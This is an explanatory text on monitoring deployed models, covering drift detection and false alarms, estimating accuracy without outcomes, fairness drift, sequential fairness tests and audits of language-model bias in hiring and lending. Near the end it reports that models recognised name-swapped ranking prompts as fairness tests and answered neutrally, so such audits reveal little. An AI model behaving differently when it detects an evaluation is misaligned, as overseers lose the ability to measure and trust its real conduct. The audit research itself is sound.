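Suppose the lender runs a KS test on each of 50 features every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, it will get at least one false alarm on about 92% of days (1 − 0.95^50). Real features are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but staff would probably still learn to ignore the alerts.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature has to reach the 0.1% level. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a day, although the chance over 30 days is still 78%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. If a test at the 5% level would detect a given shift 80% of the time, the same test at the 0.1% level would detect it only about 31% of the time.

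*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches at random from one fixed set of income data with 14 features, so any alarm was false. The simulation was run five times. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days when batches had 50 cases. On average, it raised them on 29 days with 100 cases, 12.2 days with 150 and 1.6 days with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. Much of this follows from the PSI formula. With ten bands and a large reference sample, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for n new cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200.

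Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but makes the tests less sensitive. The detailed results don't support this. The false-alarm counts for the KS test and MMD are identical with and without the correction, and the sensitivity results don't include any corrected tests. The software may have applied the correction in both cases. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about half of all days, yet the "uncorrected" KS test averaged less than one such day in 30.

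To test sensitivity, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data, using batches of 200. When the increase reached 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, the PSI on 84%, and MMD with its default kernel on none. For an increase of five years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days with drift, the PSI on 40%, and MMD on none.

A correct drift alarm may not require action. If the lender attracts more civil servants, whose repayments are easy to predict, its model's inputs change but the model's accuracy may improve. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop whose records show fewer visits from younger users. The same statistical alarm could have any of three causes. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers explains the drop, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed younger customers' behaviour,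 the shop may need to retrain its model. If the shop's own data is faulty, it needs to fix the data.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested whether detectors can tell different kinds of drift apart. The September benchmark used artificial streams of 20,000 cases. Halfway through, a threshold in the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed in some streams, the whole rule was replaced in others, and only the inputs changed in a third group. The remaining streams stayed the same. A sensitive detector can look good just by raising many alarms, so Oda also compared the detectors at settings chosen to give no false alarms on separate, unchanged streams.

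| Detector | What it watches | Result at these settings |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | Missed 60% of the threshold changes |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | Missed all the threshold changes |
| DDM and EDDM | The error rate, or the spacing between errors | Gave false alarms at every setting tried |
| D3 | Whether a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones | Missed all changes to the rule or threshold |
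| WATCH | Inputs, and how unusual the outcomes are for the model | Missed 3 of 5 threshold changes, and gave false alarms on 2 of 5 further unchanged streams |
| Oda's monitor | Inputs, and outcomes for given inputs | No misses or false alarms |

The detectors that monitor only errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which could prompt an operator to retrain the model unnecessarily. In Oda's tests, retraining after only the inputs changed used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. After the whole rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

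These results come from simple artificial data and favour Oda's own method. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Oda's monitor was slower than WATCH on abrupt changes, needing 500 to 1,650 cases where WATCH sometimes needed fewer than 60. It also depends on prompt outcomes to detect concept drift. When outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, it detected the drift 1,000 cases later.

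### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Instead of asking whether the data have changed, the lender could try to estimate the model's current accuracy. One method, importance weighting, uses old cases with known outcomes but gives more weight to those that have become more common. The weight of an application x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose the model was wrong about 20% of students and 8% of other applicants. If students made up 10% of the old applicants, the overall error rate was 9.2%. If they now make up 30%, each student in the old data gets a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of about 0.78, and the estimated error rate is 11.6%. The estimate is correct only if the error rates within the two groups have stayed the same. It is also unstable when the weights are large, a known weakness that *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) discusses. If the old data include only five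 students, those five largely determine the estimate.

Every method needs assumptions of this kind. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an operator can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data only if the operator's assumptions about the shift, together with the old data and the new inputs, determine exactly how outcomes now depend on inputs. Knowing that dependence would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so working out accuracy and building that classifier are equally hard.

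Suppose, for example, that half of the old applicants had steady jobs, and 90% of them repaid. The other half had irregular work, and 60% of them repaid. A crude model that predicts repayment for the first group and default for the second is right 65% of the time. Now suppose the share of applicants with steady jobs falls to 40%.

If this is covariate shift, each group still repays at its old rate, and the model's accuracy has fallen to 60%. If it is label shift, 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters still have steady jobs. The overall repayment rate must then have fallen from 75% to 50% to produce the new mix, and the model's accuracy has risen to 70%. The applications are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show whether the model has improved or worsened.

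Other methods use the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, in which the operator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right on 90% of old cases, the threshold is set so that 90% of them exceed it. If only 84% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. In tests on image and text data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But when rents rise and borrowers whose files haven't changed start to default, the model's confidence scores stay the same, and so does the estimated accuracy.

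Faulty data can also mislead these methods. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) predicted which customers would cancel a music subscription. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cancellations and false warnings. When they increased the share of less active users, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When they simulated a database fault that recorded half of the users as inactive, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. The weighting treated active customers with missing records as if they had stopped listening.

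Their own method first reproduces known data faults in the old cases and then applies the weights. On loans from the US online lender LendingClub with some data missing, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for ordinary weighting and 6.7 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score, assuming no change worked best. The method also requires users to know which faults have occurred.

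### Getting more from a few outcomes

Monitoring teams can drop many of these assumptions when they have some true outcomes. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in data and for declines in performance, with a known rate of false alarms for each test. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release.

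In their test for a decline, the hospital decides in advance how large a drop it will tolerate, and raises an alarm only if the evidence indicates a larger one. Detecting a decline of any size can take a modest number of outcomes. If a model's accuracy was known to be 90% and has fallen to 85%, a random sample of about 250 outcomes gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline at the 5% level. Showing that the drop exceeds a tolerated amount would take more outcomes. When final outcomes take too long, Dolin and colleagues suggest using earlier outcomes that correlate with them. The lender could use missed first payments, for example, but would have to keep checking that these still predict default.

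Testing the same model every week creates more chances for a false alarm. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe a solution due to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas. The operator calculates an upper limit U on the error rate before release and a lower limit L_t on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

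where ε is the tolerated increase. The lower limit is wide enough to hold at every point in time with a chosen probability, so the operator can check as often as it likes without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above the chosen level. (Tests by betting, which the next section explains, also allow continuous checking.) The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but the method requires outcomes.

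*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer true outcomes. A second model predicts the missing outcomes, and a few true ones correct its bias. Suppose the second model's predictions imply that the scoring model is wrong on 8% of 1,500 recent cases. On 100 other cases with known outcomes, the second model's predictions imply an error rate of 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

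Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true outcome for every 15 cases without one. In an image recognition task, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true outcomes did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no outcomes never raised an alarm. When a language model answered questions, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor that used only true outcomes. These gains are useful but small, and the method needs true outcomes for a random sample of current cases.

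Amoukou and colleagues also propose a version that needs no outcomes after release. A second model predicts which cases the first is likely to get badly wrong, and the monitor tracks how common such cases become. The false-alarm guarantee then depends on the second model not wrongly flagging a larger share of cases than it did before release. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Because the second model uses only the inputs, it can't detect pure concept drift.

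### Outcomes the lender will never see

However long a lender waits, it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses LendingClub data from 2012, with 53,367 loans whose outcomes are known and 337,277 rejected applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 (16%) of the loans. Based on these outcomes alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from about 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to about 89%, if none would have.

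Testing a lending model only on approved applicants can misrepresent its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole, as studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found. The approved group also changes with the lender's policy. If the lender raises its cut-off, fewer of its borrowers will probably default, even though the model is no better.

Lenders have long used the records of approved applicants to try to predict how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this practice in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Another approach, from Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, uses disagreement between decision-makers. If two loan officers receive similar applicants but one approves more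 of them, the extra loans provide information about people whom the stricter officer would have refused. This approach provides no information about people whom both officers refuse, and it doesn't work when a single scoring model with a fixed cut-off makes every decision, because the approval standard doesn't vary.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that together make the observed outcomes enough for an exact answer. The recorded data must include everything related to both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. A loan officer who relies on an unrecorded interview may violate the first condition. An automatic cut-off meets the first condition but violates the second, because nobody below the cut-off gets a loan.

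The lender could meet both conditions by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, but this is expensive. In the worked example from the previous section, only 160 of the 1,120 refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender approved 56 of the 1,120 at random, it should expect about 48 to default. The defaults would also harm the borrowers. Smaller loans would limit the damage, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than the larger one they asked for.

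## Tracking fairness gaps over time

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three surgical risk models for ten years to see whether differences in performance between patient groups stayed the same. Their data covered 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities. They trained the models on 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients, and women with men.

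### Ten years of surgical predictions

The groups already differed at the start, in the 2013 test data. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flags. Figures in parentheses were not distinguishable from zero.

| Gap in 2013 | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
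| Sensitivity, women minus men | (+8.6) | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Accuracy, Black minus white patients | +2.0 | (−0.5) | +1.3 |

All three models were more accurate for women than for men, but the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of the women who had the complication. Women had fewer complications than men, and the models used the same cut-off for everyone. A model that flags few women will be right about most women because most women stay well.

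Over the decade, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Pneumonia predictions became less accurate for Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. The readmission model also became less accurate overall, but its race gaps stayed stable. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had defined fairness drift as performance drift that differs between subpopulations. More generally, fairness drift is any change over time in a gap between groups, whether or not overall performance changes.

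The VA researchers also ran a second version of each model. Whenever the drift detector ADWIN found that the probabilities had become less accurate for patients as a whole, software adjusted the model using recent cases. This happened twice for the death model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The effects on fairness varied:

- For readmission, updating brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to roughly its original size.
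- For death, it slowed the growth of that gap, and for pneumonia it made no difference.
- Updating made pneumonia predictions more accurate for both Black and white patients, but the gap that had opened between them remained.
- Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updating helped men more than women and left a larger calibration gap than doing nothing.

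The last result resembles levelling down in reverse. The model that was not updated had the smaller gap only because it had become worse for men. Men accounted for 91% of the cases, which probably explains why an update fitted to all patients worked best for them.

The study was exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although it used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. It still shows that a lender can't assume an update that improves overall accuracy will also preserve fairness.

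### Did the update narrow the gap?

A lender comparing its old and new models can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because small samples exaggerate absolute gaps. If the true gap is zero, one sample might give +2 points and the next −2. These average to zero, but a lender that ignores the sign records a gap of 2 points both times.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which the old model treats the groups equally and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's measured absolute gap is about 2 points too high on average, while the new model's is almost exactly right. The estimated increase is therefore about 3 points on average instead of 5. Averaging ten months of such results makes the estimate steadier but does not reduce the bias. Keeping the sign of each gap (group A minus group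 B) avoids it.

The choice of uncertainty interval also affects an audit's conclusions. In one simulation, 2,000 audits each applied two interval methods to the same data. Switching methods raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were findings that updating had reduced the gap when it hadn't. An operator who prefers the method that gives more definite answers may therefore get more false reassurance.

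### Drift without a new model

Fairness gaps can change even when nobody changes the model. Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes according to their assessed values, which it revises every three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found that in 2017 the county over-assessed cheap homes in its southern suburbs. A home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another had an assessment-to-price ratio about 37% lower. Prices then rose much faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones, and the gap shrank to about 32% before the county revised any assessments.

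In 2023 the county introduced a new machine-learning model in these suburbs, but it had no detectable effect on the gap. The same model had halved the gap in Chicago two years earlier. Part of the suburban gap had already closed, and the price boom stalled just as the new values took effect, so those values were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. Liu concludes that fairness checks should be timed to changes in the market rather than run on a fixed schedule. The study compares homes by price and by the minority share of their neighbourhood, so it doesn't measure gaps between individual owners of different races.

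A lender's own decisions can also cause drift. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that satisfies equal opportunity by approving eligible applicants from two groups at equal rates. But if more borrowers in the poorer group default, their credit scores fall and the gap in average scores widens. The paper's monitor updates its estimate of that gap after every loan, but this requires knowing how much each repayment or default changes a score.

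### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

A gap can open at any time, so a lender might test for one every week. False alarms then accumulate, as they do when a lender tests many features at once. When approval rates are equal and each test is run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% if each test uses only that week's applications. The chance is about 32% if each test uses all the applications so far, because the results overlap. It still rises with continued testing, and a lender that tests for long enough is practically certain to get a false alarm.

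The 5% limit applies to a single test, run at a time chosen in advance. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor with a small chance of error at each moment will almost surely be wrong at some point. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a limit on the chance that the monitor is ever wrong.

One remedy is to halve the threshold with each batch of applications, using 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total risk then stays below 5%, but the threshold for the tenth batch is only 0.005%, so a gap that opens late is very hard to detect.

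### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that a lender can check after every application. An imaginary gambler bets that the system treats the groups differently, and her winnings measure the evidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. The gambler starts with wealth of 1.
2. Before each round, she chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that group 0 gets higher outputs.
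3. The lender takes one applicant from each group, and her wealth changes according to the formula below.
4. If her wealth reaches 1/α, the lender raises an alarm. For a 5% false-alarm limit, α is 0.05 and the alarm level is 20.

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (output for group 0 − output for group 1))

The output can be a score between 0 and 1, or a decision with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A test of demographic parity uses all applicants, while a test of equal opportunity uses only people who repaid, so it covers only borrowers.

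If both groups have the same average output, the difference in each round is zero on average, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next round equals her current wealth, whatever she stakes. No strategy can make a profit on average, including stopping as soon as wealth reaches 20. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20 and stopped, their wealth alone would put the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible because everyone started with 1 and wealth can't be negative. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the lender looks, a result known as Ville's inequality.

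With the approval rates from the earlier example, 50% for group A and 38% for group B, the best fixed stake is 0.24. Each pair of applicants has one of three results.

| Result for the pair | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the applicant from A gets the loan | 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.31 | 1.24 |
| Only the applicant from B gets the loan | 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Both or neither get it | 0.50 | 1 |

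The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.31 × ln(1.24) + 0.19 × ln(0.76) ≈ 0.0145

per pair. Since ln(20) is about 3.00, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 206 pairs. Luck matters a great deal, and about one run in ten would need more than 400. For comparison, a single ordinary test planned in advance needs about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

The lender wouldn't know the best stake, because that depends on the gap it is trying to find. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and use an algorithm that adjusts it after each pair, based on the results so far. The false-alarm limit still holds because each stake is still set before the result is known, but detection takes longer than it would with the best stake. Halving the gap makes the wait roughly four times as long, at least.

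The paper compares its betting test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. On credit, census and insurance data, the betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest method at a given false-alarm rate. Uncorrected permutation tests were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The betting test can also detect a gap that opens after months of equal treatment, though it may miss one that soon closes.

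### Tolerance bands and multiple groups

With enough data, the test above will raise an alarm over a gap of half a percentage point. A lender that wants to ignore gaps of up to ε can run two bets side by side, one for each direction, and subtract ε from the difference in each:

1 + λ × (output 0 − output 1 − ε) and 1 + λ × (output 1 − output 0 − ε)

The alarm sounds if either bet reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. Setting the tolerance ε at 5 percentage points would raise the number of pairs the lender in the example needs from 206 to about 740, even with the best fixed stake.

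Monitoring several groups also raises the wealth needed for an alarm. The usual approach for k comparisons is to run a separate bet for each and raise an alarm when the wealth from any one reaches k/α. For ten comparisons the threshold is 200, which increases the wait in the example from 206 pairs to about 364. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies the alternative of multiplying the wealth from all the bets. Ten bets with wealth of 1.35 each have a product of about 20, enough for an alarm. This works well when many groups have a gap, but bets on groups without one can reduce the product. It also requires comparisons that don't share applicants, and an alarm doesn't identify the affected group. The paper proposes a combined test that performs well whether few or many groups have a gap.

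### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts to catch small, persistent faults. A lender can use one to track its monthly gap:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + S_t − μ − κ)

S_t is this month's gap, μ is the normal or acceptable gap, and κ is a small allowance for noise. The lender raises an alarm when the total C_t passes a chosen level h. Narla uses an acceptable gap of 10 percentage points, an allowance of 1 point and an alarm level of 10 points. With these settings, a steady gap of 12 points adds 1 point a month to C_t and triggers an alarm in the eleventh month, while a steady gap of 20 points triggers one in the second month.

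Narla tested the chart on 21 models after a fairness correction. Nine triggered an alarm within two steps of release because the correction had never brought the gap below 10 points. Five others met that limit at first but triggered an alarm seven or eight steps into a simulated decline. The remaining seven, including all four models built on lending data, never triggered one.

Because a CUSUM chart's total can't fall below zero, a long period of equal treatment doesn't delay a later alarm. In a betting test, wealth may shrink during that period and must then recover before the test can raise an alarm. But a CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so operators choose the alarm threshold h according to how often they can accept one.

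*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated hospital data. Its chart tracked the gap in error rates between patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and commercially insured patients, in windows of 1,200 patients. Each alarm level is a multiple of the gap's normal variation.

| Alarm level | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
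|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. An alarm level that suits one hospital may therefore fail at another, so each operator needs to set the level using its own records.

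### Sequential audits from outside

The lender's staff can see every decision, but an outside auditor may have to query the model one case at a time. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for this situation that allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor compares how well the results fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a smaller one. If the larger gap fits at least 16 times as well, the auditor declares a violation. If the smaller gap fits about five times as well, the auditor declares compliance. Otherwise the auditor continues, up to 4,000 queries.

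The researchers tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and compared the predictions for men and women. When the gap in positive predictions was 9.2 points, an auditor who saw only the decisions needed an average of 2,349 queries. Access to scores reduced the average to 2,157, and access to logits, the raw numbers from which the model calculates its scores, reduced it to 708. When the gap was 17.2 points, the averages were 191 with decisions only, 94 with scores and 77 with logits.

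Gaps close to the tolerance were much harder to judge. For two models with equal-opportunity gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, the auditor who saw only decisions reached no conclusion in 80% and 70% of the runs, respectively. Seeing scores or logits did not consistently help. Audits that use them also test a different quantity, the gap in average scores or logits, which may not match the gap in decisions. Unlike the betting test, this method can end with a finding of compliance, but its stopping thresholds give no exact guarantee about errors.

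### Small and intersecting groups

Overall accuracy can hide severe drift in a small group, just as it hid the agent's errors with foreign bank statements. Monitoring women and men separately may not reveal this drift if the affected group is young women in private-sector jobs, an example from *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024).

Their method, DriftInspector, lists every combination of characteristics that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. For each combination, it compares recent performance with performance in a reference period:

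t = |old rate − new rate| / √(variance of old rate + variance of new rate)

Suppose a subgroup has 200 cases in each period and its accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. Then t is about 2.5, which would be convincing evidence of a real drop if the lender had tested only this subgroup, but not if it had tested hundreds. The method also requires true outcomes, and the minimum share excludes the smallest groups.

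Excluding small groups has a statistical justification. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model had an equalized-odds gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, but it fell to 30 points when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. The larger gap was based on a handful of people, so one different outcome could have changed it completely.

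A non-significant result in a small group is equally uninformative. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, error rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had so few patients with each disease that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap next to the measured one, so that readers don't conclude there is no disparity when there is too little data to detect one.

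Collecting data for longer helps, but sometimes not enough. If 30 of the lender's 1,000 monthly applicants belong to a group, collecting 206 pairs takes about seven months. For an intersecting group with three applicants a month, it takes almost six years. Even with over 1.7 million cases, the VA study excluded Asian and Native American patients from its comparisons by race because there were too few in each quarter.

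### Inferring unrecorded group membership

All these methods require the lender to know who belongs to which group. Roy and colleagues note that in real health records this information is often missing or poorly coded. US rules generally forbid lenders to ask personal-loan applicants about their race, so many estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

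P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she belongs to group B are 0.6 × 3 to 0.4 × 1, which gives a probability of 82%. This calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

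The lender could assign each person to the more likely group. If the assignment is wrong for a random 20% of each group, the measured gap shrinks. With 1,000 applicants per group and true approval rates of 50% and 38%, the people labelled A include 200 members of B, and vice versa. The measured rates are then 47.6% and 40.4%, so the measured gap is 7.2 points instead of 12. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule instead of failing it. A betting test on these labels would need about 570 pairs instead of 206.

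Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose 600 members of group B live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and the lender approves 30% of them. The other 400 live in mixed areas and have higher incomes, and the lender approves 50% of them. If the method labels all 400 as group A, the measured approval rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. The measured gap is then 20 points, although the true gap is still 12.

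Using the probabilities as weights avoids forcing each person into one group. An applicant with an 82% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.82 of a person in B's approval rate and 0.18 in A's. The weighted rates are right on average if the probabilities are accurate and people with the same surname and neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group. But if the lender discriminates directly by race, treating members of B worse than members of A with the same surname and neighbourhood, the weighted rates understate the gap. In the extreme case where everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to either group, the two weighted rates are identical however large the true gap is.

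Changes in inference errors can also look like fairness drift. If newer census data reduced the random error rate from 20% to 10%, the measured gap in the example would rise from 7.2 to 9.6 points without any change in the lender's decisions. Where the law allows, the lender can ask a random sample of customers to state their group, estimate the errors from their answers, and repeat this whenever the census data or its customers change.

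## Measuring fairness in generated text

A lender that monitors its scoring model often has to estimate each applicant's group, but when it tests a language model, it can write the applications itself and choose the name on each one to signal a group. The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

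### When the model gives a decision

Fairness is easiest to measure when a language model must answer yes or no, or give a score. Its output then has the same form as a predictive system's, so approval rates and impact ratios apply unchanged. When testers submit files that are identical except for the names, the base rates are equal across groups, so demographic parity no longer conflicts with equalized odds.

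But a name swap detects only different treatment. It misses the effects of career gaps and of anything else in the file that differs between groups.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested 70 decisions, including loans, job offers and visas. Their benchmark, DiscrimEval, describes a person and asks a question to which "yes" is the favourable answer. Nine ages, three genders and five races give 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in total. The researchers compared the log odds of a "yes" for other demographic groups with those for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of +1 in log odds raises a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%.

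Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which has since been replaced, favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when names signalled race than when the prompt stated it. Several changes greatly reduced the gaps, including adding a sentence saying that discrimination is illegal.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned work history, education, skills and names at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, so a comparison by race alone would have hidden most of the penalty for Black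 men.

Small differences in scores can matter near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would be hired. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar white men, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher. The researchers later tested four more models. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men.

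More recent models give different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name sounded Black or white. Each model decided separately whether to call each candidate, so only pairs in which it called one candidate and not the other contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 called only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

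None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in the older generation.

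The two résumé studies disagree even about GPT-3.5, which favoured women in one and men in the other. They used different résumés, and one asked the model for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites a similar conflict between two audits of a single version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening while the other found neither.

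In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains such conflicts. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-sounding names 0.2 percentage points less often than white-sounding ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

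In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured. The models always ranked the four candidates equal when they differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the names appeared on applications of varying quality. A lender will therefore learn very little about a model's fairness by showing it four obvious copies of an application side by side.

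The study doesn't prove that the models are fair. It used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and its lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported for charitable aid.

### What changes with free text

Suppose a customer asks the lender's assistant whether she should apply for a loan after missing a credit card payment. The assistant might tell her to apply now, wait six months or see a debt adviser, and a competent human adviser could defend any of the three. An evaluator therefore has no fixed list of outcomes from which to calculate an approval rate, and often no single correct answer from which to calculate an error rate.

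Replies also vary from run to run. If the assistant advises waiting in 30% of its replies, regardless of who asks, two customers with the same question will get different advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). So if a woman is told to wait and a man is told to apply, that difference alone is not evidence of bias.

The lender also has to decide what kind of harm it is looking for, because each kind needs its own measurement.

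| Harm | What goes wrong | Example for the assistant | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Someone loses a loan, a job or another opportunity | It discourages women from applying | Replies that advise against applying |
| Quality of service | The system works less well for some people | It misstates fees more often to customers with foreign names | Wrong answers and refusals |
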